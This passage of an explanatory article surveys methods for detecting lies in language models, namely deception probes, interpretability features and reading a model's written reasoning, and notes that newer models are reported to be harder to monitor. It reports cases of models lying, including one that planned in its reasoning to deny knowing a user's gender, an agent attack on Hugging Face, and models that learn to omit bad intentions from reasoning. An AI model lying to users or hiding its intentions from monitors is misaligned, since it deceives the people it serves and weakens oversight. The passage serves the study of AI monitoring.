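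Von Klinski and colleagues count false statements a model makes while playing a character as lies if they contradict what it normally says. That is debatable, because a user who asks the model to play a flat-earther expects false claims. A probe that doesn't flag those claims may not be wrong, but one that favors "[11]" certainly is.

Their own probe, in the last row, did best, partly because they designed its training to avoid these errors. Other problems probably remain. On a newer model, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the formatting test and two similar ones, but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed a character's instructions.

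Looking for individual features inside a model hasn't solved the problem either. In the secret-role game, DeLeeuw and colleagues found that features labeled as related to deception were rarely active when models lied, and turning such features down did not stop the lies.

### Reading written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it is similar to a court being able to read a witness's private notes. The model that denied having information about the user's gender had written in its reasoning that the user was female and that it should deny knowing this.

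Another model that read this kind of reasoning identified trained lies with 82 percent accuracy, better than any probe. Cooney and colleagues caution that the figure is partly an artifact, because they kept only examples in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, which removed the hardest cases.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer from whether someone monitoring the model can use that reasoning. Reasoning that leaves out some steps may still reveal a plan to deceive.

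Developers report that the newest models are harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessors. Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind says that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, though Argon's reasoning is still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

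A model's written reasoning is still useful evidence. OpenAI has said that its monitoring system would probably have caught its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face if it had been running. But training can make this evidence unreliable, as it can with tone. If developers penalize a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out while still acting on them. A stated plan to deceive is therefore a good reason to investigate, but innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence of honesty.
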